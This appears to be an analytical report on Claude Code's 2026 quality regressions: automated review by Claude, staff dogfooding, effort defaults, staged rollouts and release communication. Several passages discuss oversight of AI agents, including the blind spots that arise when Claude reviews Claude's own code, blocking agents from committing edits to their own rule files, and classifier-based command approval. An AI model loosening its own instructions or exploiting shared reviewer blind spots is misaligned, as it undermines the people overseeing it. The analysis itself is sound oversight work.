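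InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) lists three problems that the team disclosed about the process: a pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code, and the team does not yet have one of the controls it needs. Paddo notes that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

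InfoQ also highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That could make it harder to catch bugs like the thinking bug, which took knowledge of several systems to spot. But people were reviewing more of the code in March, and none of them spotted that bug.

### What customers received

Anthropic has largely kept its promise to ship the improved reviewer to customers. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Code Review had moved from preview to general availability by 24 November. It is now one of three agents in Claude Ship. PR Steward, which handles failed tests and review comments, and Claude Approvals are still in beta. It is less clear whether customers have the support for additional repositories that Anthropic singled out in April. Anthropic's product documentation describes agents that analyse the change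 and the "surrounding code".

Customers can also run a review on their own computers, at effort levels from low to max. At low effort, the review shows only the findings Claude is most sure of, while higher levels add less certain ones. Each team can therefore choose whether to risk more missed bugs or more false alarms. The single figure of under 1% incorrect findings does not show this tradeoff.

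The /ship command opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings it judges valid, and watches the pull request for up to seven days. Osmani notes that it will not commit changes to files that set rules, such as CLAUDE.md, so a user has to commit those by hand. This keeps an agent from loosening its own instructions unnoticed.

In its training material, Anthropic advises customers to keep people in charge of approving code changes. It warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so teams should give every part of the code a human owner and require that owner's approval. This is stricter than the practice Wang describes, where some changes need no human approval.

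The same material gives an example relevant to the thinking bug. A reviewer finds that a web page requests data too often, but only because it has read the project's written plan, which calls for caching. Anthropic's design similarly called for old thinking to be cleared once. A reviewer with that requirement in writing could check the code against it.

### Claude reviewing Claude

By October, Claude was writing most of Claude Code and doing most of the reviewing. paddo objects that every automated reviewer is Claude, so several may share a blind spot.

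Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses 30% of serious bugs. If five reviewers make their mistakes independently, all five miss the same bug only 0.3⁵ of the time, or about 0.2%. But if all five share a blind spot covering 10% of the bugs, and their other misses are independent, then together they miss just over 10%, even though each reviewer still misses 30%. Adding more votes from the same model can't bring that figure below 10%.

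To see whether other models help, paddo examined logs from 20 September to 27 October. In 51 cases, a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45, it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one, such as a refund counted twice. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

These results are suggestive, but the logs don't show how many bugs a second review by Claude might have found that the first one missed, which is the most important comparison. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 serious cases. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and paddo acknowledges that some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews.

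A separate experiment by the same developer addresses the blind spot more directly. On one change, Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. More votes can't remove a repeated error like this, although the experiment involved writing code, not reviewing it.

The main argument for Anthropic's approach is scale. Wang reports that changes per day in its large repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours a day, or eight-hour days for 625 people. Human reviewers facing that volume would skim, and even careful ones missed the thinking bug. Anthropic can also measure an automated reviewer by rerunning it on every past incident after each adjustment, which it can't do with a human reviewer.

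The back-test partly supports both sides. Opus 4.7 found the bug that Opus 4.6 missed, so one version of Claude can catch what another overlooks. But a company that reviews new code with its current model has to wait for the next one to get that benefit, while a competitor's model is available immediately. Adding a competitor's model for the riskiest changes seems worthwhile if someone checks its findings, since many such findings in paddo's logs were wrong.

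Tests are a more independent check than another reviewer, because the result doesn't depend on any model's assessment of the code. But Claude now writes many of the tests too. If its code relies on the wrong assumption that a setting will reset itself, its test may send only one message after the break and miss the bug.

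## Having staff use the public version

Dogfooding means having a company's staff use its own product for their daily work. It helps because someone who uses a product all day runs into problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's staff call it "ant fooding", according to the July interview that Willison published. Dogfooding is particularly useful for questions of taste. Thariq Shihipar said that the tool Claude uses to ask the user a question was hard to write an eval for, because its value depends partly on what people like. The team had fewer evals when he introduced the tool, and relied mostly on dogfooding.

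In Anthropic's June account, Fiona Fung lists the practice among a few "non-negotiable" principles for the Claude Code team and its partners from other departments. So people at Anthropic were using Claude Code every day while the thinking bug was live, and they did not catch it.

### Why staff missed the thinking bug

One reason for having staff use the public version is that they often ran a different one. *Claude Code's Dual Build*, by Monzón, reports that the source code that leaked in March gave only employees stronger instructions, additional tools, and a header that switched on extra features on Anthropic's servers.

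InfoQ (2026) gave these different builds as a reason dogfooding missed the regressions. But they don't fully explain why it missed the thinking bug, because Anthropic also tested external builds and still could not reproduce the bug at first. The company blamed that difficulty on two unrelated changes.

One experiment, on message queuing, ran on Anthropic's servers and only for staff. Message queuing presumably determines what happens to a message that a user sends while Claude is still working. The bug did the most damage when users sent such messages. If the experiment handled them differently, it could have hidden the worst symptoms from staff. Anthropic did not explain how the experiment was connected to the bug.

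The other was a change in how Claude Code displays thinking. It happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so testing external builds did not reveal it. The customers who encountered the bug were presumably using a different interface, such as Cowork, or command-line sessions where the display change did not suppress it.

### What a larger share can catch

Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use the public build. As of December 2026, it is not known to have said how large that share would be. It also did not say whether it would count people or hours of use. An employee who opens the public build once a week would count the same as a daily user in a count of people, but would add little to a count of hours.

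The number of people matters most when each person has only a small chance of noticing a fault. Suppose each person on the public build has a 1% chance per week of noticing and reporting it. With 50 people, the chance of at least one report in a week is 39%, and with 500 it is 99%. But if all 500 share a setting that suppresses the fault, the chance is zero. The display change suppressed the thinking bug in most command-line sessions, so having staff use the public build might not have exposed it much sooner.

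More people would not have helped much with the brevity instruction either. Someone who gives Claude 50 tasks a week and sees 30% of them fail has 15 failures. A drop of 3 percentage points in the success rate would raise that to 16.5, and nobody would notice the difference in a week. The public build would at least have given staff the same combination of brevity requests as customers, which their own version did not.

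Staff who run the public build get each change on the same day as customers, so they can help get a regression fixed sooner, but they can't stop it from reaching customers. To find a fault before customers do, they would have to run the finished build before its release. Anthropic has not said whether its promise covers such builds.

### The same build with different flags

Anthropic can switch features on and off from its servers with flags, so the same build can behave differently depending on which flags are set. The release notes for v2.1.251 mention "accounts whose startup default is auto mode", which implies that other accounts start in a different mode on that version. In auto mode, a classifier judges the model's commands so that the user doesn't have to approve each one.

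The independent *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) labels its observations "configuration-specific", meaning that they record what one installation did on one date. Wang describes a "latest" release channel and a "stable" one that trails it, so even the public build is not a single version.

For staff use to be a fair test of what customers get, several things have to match.

| What has to match | How staff might differ | What the difference could hide |
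|---|---|---|
| Server flags | Experiments that run only for staff | Faults that the experiment masks |
| Account and usage limits | Higher limits, or none | Sessions that use too many tokens |
| Settings | High effort chosen by hand | A lower default |
| Session habits | A new session for each task | Faults in resumed sessions |
| Type of work | Short fixes in familiar code | Lost reasoning in long jobs |

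**Account and limits.** Anthropic has not published what usage limits its staff have. An employee without a weekly limit would have had little reason to notice that the thinking bug made sessions more expensive. The increase would be easier to notice now because v2.1.251 added a line to `/cost` showing how much of a session came from the prompt cache and how often requests missed it. Defaults can also depend on the type of account. In April, Max subscribers got high effort back as the default about two weeks after Enterprise customers.

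An Anthropic help page on the Claude Code team's habits recommends "Opus with thinking for everything". People who choose the strongest settings don't notice when the company lowers the default. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny does not customize Claude Code, which makes him closer to an ordinary user in this respect.

The same article reports that Cherny runs five sessions in his terminal and another five to ten on Anthropic's website, all in parallel. Probably few customers work like that. Habits vary even among colleagues. Remote control lets people steer a session on their own computer from a phone. Cat Wu told Willison that she never saw the need for it because she starts her tasks, which she called very easy, directly in the cloud. After its release, many people told her that every night they plugged in their laptops,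 opened several sessions and controlled them from the couch.

In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small repairs that people would otherwise have put off. Its security team used Claude Code to analyze unfamiliar code, and its alignment researchers used it to build visualizations of their data. The variety of this work makes staff better testers, but it doesn't show how many of them do long jobs like Vanik's compiler work.

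The work has also shifted since April. By July, an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's Slack channels, was landing 65% of the pull requests from Anthropic's product engineers. Wu said Claude Code was still best for the most complex tasks. If staff now use it mainly for those tasks, they are more likely to notice a loss of reasoning and less likely to notice a fault in routine work.

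Customers also differ from one another. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* advised readers to copy the staff version's word limits into their own CLAUDE.md files. Anyone who followed this advice would have kept the limits after Anthropic removed them from the system prompt on 20 April. Five effort levels, two release channels, five kinds of account, three interfaces and two ways of displaying thinking would alone make 300 combinations. Staff can't try them all, but Anthropic could give each tester the settings and limits of a randomly chosen type of customer, with common types chosen more often. It has not said that it does this.

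### Fewer testers for new features

While staff use the public build, they are not testing unreleased features, and those tests can be valuable. Anthropic's employees had auto mode from January, and the public first got it on 24 March. Wu said the company used that time to make it more robust.

Anthropic could move many employees to the public build without missing many common faults in new features, but it would miss more of the rare ones. Suppose 500 employees test a new feature and each has a 1% chance of finding a particular fault. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 99%, and it is still 92% if half of them move to the public build. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the same move reduces the chance from 39% to 22%.

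Rotating staff would spread this burden. If everyone spent one week in four on the public build, three quarters of the staff would always be testing new features, and everyone could compare the two versions directly. But a week may be too short to notice a small decline, and people might blame a loss of quality on a missing feature.

Staff also need to know which version they are running, which can be difficult. In early July, Willison asked Shihipar whether Claude Code was already shipping on a rewritten version of Bun, the software that runs its code. Shihipar replied, "Internally we have." Willison later added that Anthropic had apparently shipped the rewrite to everyone on 17 June. If so, a member of the team described part of the public build as internal about two weeks after its release.

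### The bar for use and retention

In the same interview, Wu said that new features go first to everyone at Anthropic and to some early customers who give blunt feedback, and ship only if they have enough active users and enough of those users keep using them (retention). The conference organizer, AI Engineer (2026), notes that Wu did not give either threshold. Wang's October account describes the steps in the same order.

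Giving staff new features first seems to conflict with the April promise to have them use the version customers already have. Anthropic can do both if it divides people or their time between the two versions, but neither account explains how it does so. The practice also predates the postmortem. *On Building Claude Code*, a short note from September 2025, described heavy staff use as the test for shipping a feature. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a conference talk later that year, Wolff argued for dogfooding and for quickly withdrawing features that don't work out. The July account is therefore evidence of a long-standing habit, and doesn't show that more staff now use the public build.

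The bar makes sense for optional features. If people try remote control and then stop using it, it probably isn't useful or polished enough. Wu said the bar also motivates engineers because they know exactly what a feature has to achieve.

But users didn't choose to have old thinking cleared or a word limit added to the system prompt, so there was no separate use of those changes to measure. Users could change the default effort level. After the first complaints, Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thinking. Most users still stayed on medium, so retention would have made that default look successful, yet Anthropic reversed it after more customers complained.

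People may also keep using something that has become much worse, as long as it is still better than doing without it. Suppose a feature saves 10 minutes when it works and causes an hour of repairs when it fails. It saves an average of 6.5 minutes per use if it fails 5% of the time, but 3 minutes if it fails 10% of the time. The benefit has fallen by more than half, but a sensible user would still keep the feature, so retention might not change.

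For Claude Code as a whole, retention within the team is even less informative, because the rules require everyone to use it. Active use could rise during a regression, as people send more messages to correct mistakes. Counts like Vanik's, such as interruptions per 1,000 tool calls, would be more informative, especially if Anthropic compared them across the public and internal builds on similar work.

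## Releasing changes to defaults in stages

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. Most users kept the new default, but Anthropic later called it the wrong tradeoff and restored high effort. Its tests had already shown the loss in quality, but it had no way to learn how customers would react before it changed the setting for all of them. Anthropic has since promised soak periods, broader evals and gradual rollouts, which address that gap.

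### How medium became the default

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), Claude thinks longer, reads more files, runs more checks and takes more steps at higher effort before it returns to the user. At lower effort, it asks the user for context more often. Anthropic trains its models to behave differently at each level.

Anthropic sets the effort levels by looking at how a model's results improve as it does more computing per answer and picking points along that curve. The product team then chooses one point as the default. For Opus 4.6, it first chose high, which made the interface appear frozen for some users and used a disproportionate number of their tokens.

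On 4 March Anthropic accepted slightly less capability in return for shorter waits and usage limits that lasted longer. Boris Cherny later wrote as bcherny that the team tries not to change users' settings for them, so the dialog that announced medium effort let users opt out. On 6 March he also posted on X that a choice of low or high effort would carry over to the next session, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

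Anthropic first treated the complaints that followed as a sign that users didn't know about the effort setting, so it used notices and a selector to make the setting more visible. It began restoring high effort only on 7 April, after more customers had complained. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced xhigh as the default and recommended it for most agentic coding.

### The case for medium

Medium effort had advantages. According to Fortune (2026), Cherny explained that users had complained about how many tokens Claude used per task. For a subscriber who regularly reaches a usage limit, using fewer tokens can matter more than a small difference in quality.

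Suppose a subscriber's weekly allowance covers 100 tasks at medium effort, and high effort uses 50% more tokens per task. The allowance covers only 67 tasks at high effort. If Claude solves 70% of tasks at medium and 73% at high, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance gets 70 tasks solved at medium and 49 at high. But a subscriber with only 40 tasks a week never reaches the limit, and gets 28 solved at medium and 29 at high. The first subscriber should prefer medium, while the second has a small reason to prefer high.

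Some users choose lower effort when they have the option. In *Using Opus 5 'Low' is better than expected*, a developer who had never gone below xhigh describes switching to low for a large project. Low effort was faster, and the developer cared more about not running out of usage partway through the day than about a little extra reasoning. The work was mostly interface design, where a person can see many mistakes immediately.

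Higher effort can also take longer without improving results. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one mid-tier model three times at each of low, medium and high effort on two small tests: a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten maths and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, but high effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the program and a third longer on the problems. Saxton also cites a test by the company FutureSearch in which higher effort gave equal or worse scores for three of four leading models on web research, where the difficulty lay in finding information.

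Anthropic could have helped users whose interface froze without reducing effort for everyone else. It could have shown more progress during long turns, or offered to lower effort after an unusually long wait. Neither change would have reduced token use, so usage limits would still have been an argument for a lower default.

### Why people keep a default

Users may stay on medium because they prefer it, missed the dialog, don't know what effort does, or assume that Anthropic has chosen well. In its July guide, Anthropic tells people to use the default for most tasks, so many people who follow that advice would also have stayed on high if that had been the default.

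A little arithmetic shows how far this can distort the picture. Imagine that 85% of users keep whatever default they get, and the other 15% compare the levels and choose. If only a fifth of those who choose prefer medium, the share on medium is still

85% + 0.2 × 15% = 88%

If high were the default, 97% of the same people would use it. Either default would look overwhelmingly popular, even though four in five of the people who compared the two preferred high.

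Anthropic could have measured how much the default affects which setting people use by giving medium to one random group and high to another. If nearly everyone in both groups kept their setting, the retention figures would be weak evidence of preference, and differences between the groups in interruptions, repeated requests and complaints would be more informative. People who changed the setting are also an unreliable guide to the rest, because they are probably heavier users with harder work.

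Individual programmers also have trouble comparing the two levels. A programmer who gets a poor answer at medium effort doesn't see what high effort would have produced. Even if they rerun the task at high effort, they can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the effort level or from ordinary variation between attempts.

### Losses on hard tasks

Saxton's tests could not show a benefit from high effort, because the model already got everything right at low. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) does report a benefit on harder work, using the 50 hardest tasks of a coding benchmark called FrontierCode. Fable 5 solved 11.5% of them at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at max, for $19.00.

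Low effort was still cheaper per solved task, at about $47 against $61, but it left far more tasks unsolved. An engineer who needs one particular bug fixed may care only about the chance of solving it, while a company that runs thousands of interchangeable jobs may care mostly about the cost per solved task.

If tasks like these make up 5% of a product's use and the rest are as easy as Saxton's, moving from max to low reduces the overall success rate by only about 1 percentage point. By the formula for separate samples used earlier for coding evals, detecting a 1-point fall from 70% takes about 33,000 runs per version, while detecting the fall from 30.9% to 11.5% on the hard tasks takes about 66. An eval suite therefore needs to report hard tasks separately, because adding more tasks to the average may not make the loss any easier to detect.

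These figures don't show how large the loss was in March, because the step from high to medium is smaller than the step from max to low, and Opus 4.6 is a different model. Anthropic has not published its March results by difficulty.

### The three promised controls

A broader eval suite can reveal quality losses before release and which tasks they affect. A soak period gives problems time to appear. Some faults appear only in a long session or after an overnight break, and subscribers may not notice faster token use until they reach their weekly limit. A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad change affects. If Anthropic chooses the first users at random, the remaining users form a comparison group. Complaints from people who have merely read about a decline should then appear in both groups.

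In April, Anthropic restored high effort as the default partly in stages. Cherny had said that the company would test this default for Team and Enterprise customers, and they got it about two weeks before individual subscribers. But business customers and individuals differ in their work and their limits, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the setting.

Anthropic has not published a standard release plan. The table gives an invented one for lowering a default from high to medium.

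| Stage | Who gets medium | Minimum time | Stop and restore high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evals | Nobody | None | The hardest group of tasks loses more than 2 points |
| Soak | Half of the staff on the public build | 1 week | Unfinished work or interruptions clearly increase |
| First release | 1% of users | 1 week | Complaints about quality double |
| Wider release | 10% of users | 2 weeks | Complaints about quality or interruptions rise by a fifth |
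| Near-full release | 95% of users | 4 weeks | The 5% still on high have clearly fewer complaints about quality |

The team should write down the conditions for stopping the rollout before the first release, because engineers who have spent weeks on a change can usually find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result as noise. Someone also needs the authority to restore the old setting without a long discussion. A server flag would let them do this without waiting for users to update.

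Each user should stay in one group. If someone got high effort in the morning and medium in the afternoon, a mistake from one session could cause a complaint in the next. The comparison should exclude people who have chosen their own effort level, since the default doesn't affect them and including them would make any difference look smaller.

The final stage keeps a small group on the old setting after most users have moved. This helps detect harms that take time to appear, such as poor code that causes trouble three weeks later. But that group gets a different product for longer, which is awkward if Anthropic believes the new setting is better.

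Staging would probably have limited the harm from the thinking bug too. In resumed sessions, the affected group would have read a much smaller share of its tokens from the prompt cache than the comparison group. The harm from the brevity instruction would have been harder to catch, because a 3% loss on one kind of coding task might barely change how often people complain.

### How many sessions a stage needs

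Negative feedback is a natural stop condition, but most users don't report on most sessions. Suppose 1% of sessions normally receive negative feedback and a change raises this to 1.2%. With the same 5% false alarm risk and 80% power as before, the number of sessions in each group is

n = 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 0.002² ≈ 43,000

| Rise in negative feedback | Sessions per group |
|---|---|
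| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 |

A popular product can reach these numbers quickly. At a hypothetical million sessions a day, a 1% group would produce 43,000 sessions in just over four days. The comparison group could be much larger than the test group, which would then need only about 23,000 sessions.

Sessions from the same person are not independent, however, because some people may complain more readily than others. If each person contributes 20 sessions and the correlation between responses from the same person is 0.05, the required number of sessions rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group would then need about 84,000 sessions from 4,200 people.

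Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. A team that checks the results ten times during a rollout, and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. It can prevent this by setting a stricter threshold for the early checks. A large, sudden fall in quality would still stop the release on the first day.

The total amount of negative feedback could be misleading for a change to effort. Suppose 0.4% of sessions at high effort bring complaints about slowness and 0.6% bring complaints about quality, and medium effort changes these to 0.2% and 0.8%. The total stays at 1%, so Anthropic would continue the release if it looked only at the total. To detect the rise in quality complaints, it would have to separate complaints by cause and collect about 27,000 sessions per group.

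Records of what users do can reveal a change in fewer sessions than their reports can. Vanik's logs averaged about 34 tool calls per session. At that rate, detecting a rise in interruptions from 2.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 calls would take about 6,300 sessions per group, ignoring the correlation between calls in one session. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2%, the same relative increase, would take about seven times as many. But interruptions are ambiguous, because people also stop a model that is working well but slowly. Lower effort could reduce those interruptions while increasing the ones caused by mistakes.

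### Who decides that the rule applies

Anthropic has not said who judges whether a change "could trade off against intelligence". If the engineer proposing the change makes that judgment, they might see no reason to apply the controls to what looks like an efficiency gain, such as clearing old thinking.

A more mechanical rule would cover any change to what the model receives. Before each release, a program could run the old and new harnesses on the same recorded sessions and compare the requests. A difference in the effort value, the history, the system prompt or the tool descriptions would trigger the extra steps. The comparison would have caught all three spring changes without anyone having to predict the harm, if the recordings included a resumed session.

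Staged releases are difficult because Claude Code changes so often. It went from v2.1.116 on 20 April to at least v2.1.318 by late November, nearly one version number a day. If every change to requests got a two-week rollout, many experiments would run at once, and some would interact. Anthropic could assign users to each experiment independently and compare combinations, but detecting small interactions takes a lot of data. It could also reserve the longest rollouts for changes that affect many requests, such as a new default, and release minor edits after evals alone.

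A person would still have to draw that line, preferably someone other than the author of the change. The system prompt has a code owner, but the Claude Code team has not described one for effort defaults.

### The effort experiment of August 2026

In August, a developer found that "high" effort appeared as the number 10 in some Fable 5 sessions from v2.1.236 onward. The changelog didn't mention this. Thariq Shihipar replied that Anthropic was experimenting with how the named levels map to numbers. He said the number means nothing by itself and that evals had shown no loss. The exchange spread through a forum thread and a repost.

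The developer observed only a number, so the claim that Claude was now working less hard was an inference. BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) soon presented it as fact, telling readers that for some users the high setting "now performs like the previous 'low' setting". The article gave no measurements of performance.

Shihipar was right that the number alone can't establish this, because Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model. In April, Cherny had given 85 as the value for medium effort on Opus 4.6. Comparing that with the value for Fable 5 at "high" would wrongly suggest that Fable 5 was using about an eighth as much effort.

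But changing the number within one model could still matter. Martin writes that effort settings become part of the prompt, ahead of the user's content, which may be how the developer saw one. Anthropic's July guide explains that a model learns during training how to respond to each effort level, and that its weights then stay fixed. If the same Fable 5 weights received 10 where they had previously received a higher number, the model's behavior would probably have changed somewhat. If Anthropic had also changed the model or translated the number on its servers, behavior could have stayed the same. Shihipar's reply does not settle which of these happened.

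A user could have tested the inference by running the same difficult tasks at "high" under the old and new mappings and comparing tokens used, files read and tasks solved. If Claude Code used fewer tokens under the new mapping but solved as many tasks, the setting would be more efficient. If it also solved fewer tasks, that would support the complaint.

The episode is moderately encouraging evidence about the April promises. The new mapping reached only some sessions, and Anthropic ran evals, so two of the three controls seem to have been in use. But Anthropic has not published the evals, the smallest loss they could have detected, the share of users involved or any stop condition. It had also found no loss from the brevity instruction before releasing it.

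### Defaults and guidance in late 2026

Medium effort has returned as a default. Anthropic's *Model configuration* gave these defaults for Claude Code in late November:

| Models | Default effort |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | medium |
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | high |
| Opus 4.7 | xhigh |

An organization can set a different default or cap the level, and users can save their own level for each model. The `max` level normally lasts only one session.

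Anthropic has a better reason for the new medium default than it had for the one in March. It found that Opus 5.5 at medium effort equals or beats Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge-work evals, so someone who upgrades and accepts both defaults should get results at least as good as before, on average. The March change lowered the effort level without changing the model. Still, comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 doesn't show how much better Opus 5.5 would do at high.

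The upgrade can also override a user's saved effort level. Claude Code used to save one level for all models. If a user saved "high" that way, the setting doesn't apply to Opus 5.5, which starts at medium until the user chooses again. Anthropic advises against carrying a level over because Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. That reason is technically sound, but a user who deliberately chose high may not notice that the choice no longer applies.

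When a safety classifier flags a request, Claude Code may move the session from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 and keep the effort level. A session at Opus 5.5's default of medium then stays at medium, although Opus 4.8 normally defaults to high. Tests of each model at its own default would not cover that combination.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting at high effort, the API default. Moving from medium to high improved scores on most of the coding and knowledge-work evals Anthropic tracks. Moving from high to xhigh improved scores on its internal coding evals only slightly and used many more tokens. At low and medium, the model is more likely to stop before finishing a long task. The guide tells developers to test several effort levels on their own work each time they change models.

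Anthropic recommends medium on Opus 5.5 for everyday engineering with a clear scope, such as adding a feature. It recommends high where edge cases are likely, such as when fixing a bug in an existing codebase. Bug fixing is one of the most common jobs for a coding agent, and Claude Code users on Opus 5.5 who follow this advice have to raise the setting from its default of medium.

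## Telling users about changes

Anthropic announced the lower effort default when it shipped in March, but some customers missed the announcement. In the bcherny thread on Hacker News, the user richardjennings wrote that they learned of the change only when Claude's output got much worse, and that fixing the damage took perhaps a day. Customers heard nothing about the other two changes until the postmortem.

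### March and April, channel by channel

| Date | Channel | What Anthropic told users |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Dialog in Claude Code, release notes | The default is now medium, and users can change it |
| 6 March | X | A choice of low or high effort carries over to the next session |
| After 4 March | Startup notices, effort selector | Which effort level is in use |
| 6 April | GitHub, Hacker News | Adaptive thinking and medium effort affected thinking; the header only hides it |
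| 7 April | Release notes | High effort is back for business and API customers |
| 11 April | Public statement by a staff member | There is no evidence for the strongest claims about quality |
| 22 April | Release notes | High effort is back for Pro and Max |
| 23 April | Engineering blog | Three changes caused the complaints |

Most of these messages were about effort. They helped people whose problem was the default effort level, but they pointed everyone else to a setting that could not fix the thinking bug.

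Boris Cherny's reply of 6 April was the most detailed, and users received it badly. According to Maier, it drew 90 upvotes and 544 downvotes in a thread with 583 comments. The issue closed the same day, although the thinking bug stayed live for four more days. Users who had come to report forgetfulness could reasonably conclude that Anthropic considered the matter settled.

### The case for speaking earlier

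LeadDev described Anthropic as largely silent during the weeks of complaints. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told the site that developers rarely interpret silence charitably and that it tends to amplify speculation. He wanted status updates, notices in the product and an acknowledgement that something was under investigation, even before anyone knew the cause. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting" people who raised concerns.

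Anthropic's defence is that it did not yet know the causes. Early explanations can also be wrong, and Cherny had to withdraw his explanation for one user's sessions within hours.

Anthropic could have published several facts before it had a diagnosis. It had been investigating since early March, and it knew what it had changed in the harness and when. In early April, it could have posted a notice listing the 26 March change that cleared old thinking, and asked users who found Claude forgetful whether they had resumed those sessions after a long break. Users could then have tested the connection themselves. The notice would probably have prompted some mistaken reports too.

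The defence also doesn't cover the 13 days after 10 April, when Anthropic had found and fixed the thinking bug but had not told users. The faulty setting stayed on until the Claude Code process exited, so someone who kept an old session open could still have the bug after the fix was available. A one-line notice to update and restart would have helped them. Anthropic could have announced this fix separately, though it may have wanted to finish its investigation and explain everything together.

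### The status page

When its services fail, Anthropic tells users before it knows the cause. *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), Anthropic's record of an outage on 29 September, shows that errors began at 14:00 UTC and the first notice appeared at 14:21. Anthropic posted five more notices by 15:11. In one of them, it warned signed-in users not to sign out because many would not have been able to sign back in.

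Outages are easier to announce than declines in quality because a server can count failed requests. It counts a fluent answer as a success even if the answer doesn't reflect an earlier decision. The wording of the status page can also mislead users. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) concerns elevated errors on 27 November, not worse answers. A user who suspects a decline in quality and finds no incident on the page can conclude only that requests are getting through.

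A separate category for suspected quality problems would fill this gap. Anthropic would need a threshold for opening an incident, such as several matching reports with examples, or it would announce an investigation every time complaints surged. It would also have to close incidents publicly when it found nothing.

### What @ClaudeDevs has carried

In April, Anthropic promised to use @ClaudeDevs to explain product decisions and its reasoning "in depth". It came close to keeping that promise in August with auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts. 9to5Mac's *PSA* reported a week ahead that auto mode would become the default for Pro, Max and Team users on 14 August, unless they or an administrator had pinned another setting.

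Arkolith's *Claude Code Auto Mode Becomes the Default Next Week* cites the reason given for the change in a @ClaudeDevs thread, which is that auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests, while manual approval caught 14%. Users also got a notice in the product. In its weekly digest, Anthropic explained how to switch early and said that people who had set their own default would keep it unless they accepted a one-time prompt. The week's warning was an improvement on March, when the dialog arrived together with the change.

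The account's late-August notice about usage limits was less clear. Reece (2026), a developer who quoted it in full, called it as convoluted as possible and had to read it several times. The notice began by saying that Anthropic was permanently raising standard weekly limits by 25% from 14 September. But a temporary 50% increase was in force at the time, so an allowance of 150 tasks would fall to 125. The second paragraph did state that this was a 17% reduction. The notice gave about two weeks' warning and promised "exciting changes", but it did not explain the cut.

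Advance notice is also less useful when the plan may change. In May, Anthropic announced that it would move the Agent SDK, unattended Claude Code runs and third-party apps from subscription limits to a separate monthly credit. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to take effect, according to Claude Marketplaces. Customers kept the existing arrangement, which many probably preferred, but anyone who had already rebuilt their workflow to save credit had done unnecessary work.

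None of these announcements dealt with a suspected fault, so they don't show how Anthropic would use the account during another episode like April's. A staff member explained the August effort experiment after a developer had found the change.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has kept up the promised GitHub threads. Reece and Arkolith both linked to X. The threads matter because people search GitHub for existing bugs before filing new ones, and they won't find announcements on X that way.

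### What the changelog leaves out

Anthropic generates its *Claude Code changelog* from a file in the GitHub repository. The changelog lists changes by version and date, but its coverage of changes that could affect answers is uneven.

| Change | In the release notes? |
|---|---|
| Default effort lowered, 4 March | Yes |
| Old thinking cleared, 26 March | No |
| Thinking bug fixed, 10 April | No |
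| Word limits added and removed, 16 and 20 April | No |
| Default effort raised for Pro and Max, 22 April | Yes |
| Shorter system prompt for newer models, late May | Yes |
| New effort numbers in some sessions, August | No |
| AGENTS.md read where a project has no CLAUDE.md, 18 September | Yes |

Changes to defaults usually appear, but changes to prompts appear only sometimes. The AGENTS.md entry is a good model because users can learn from it what Claude Code will now read, when it will do so, and where to turn this off. The same version fixed a fault that removed part of the first message in some continued sessions and caused a full cache miss. This fault resembles the thinking bug in its effect on cost, so Anthropic now publishes at least some faults of this kind.

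Important changelog entries are easy to overlook. The September version has more than 40 entries, mostly about crashes, plugins and unusual configurations. Outside summaries can help. *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026) listed the higher default for Pro and Max among four key changes in the version of 22 April. Anthropic's own weekly selection, *What's New*, covers the features most likely to change how people work and sends readers to the changelog for "every bug fix and minor improvement", though in April this would not have led them to the thinking fix.

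Some outsiders also track the instructions in each release. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code* reported that version 2.1.268, from September, included stricter rules for describing skills and clearer guidance for agents on subagents and network access. Comparing releases can reveal new text on the user's computer, but not changes Anthropic makes on its servers, which may not need a new version. A changelog organised by version has no natural place for those changes, so Anthropic would need a second list organised by date.

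### Reports from users

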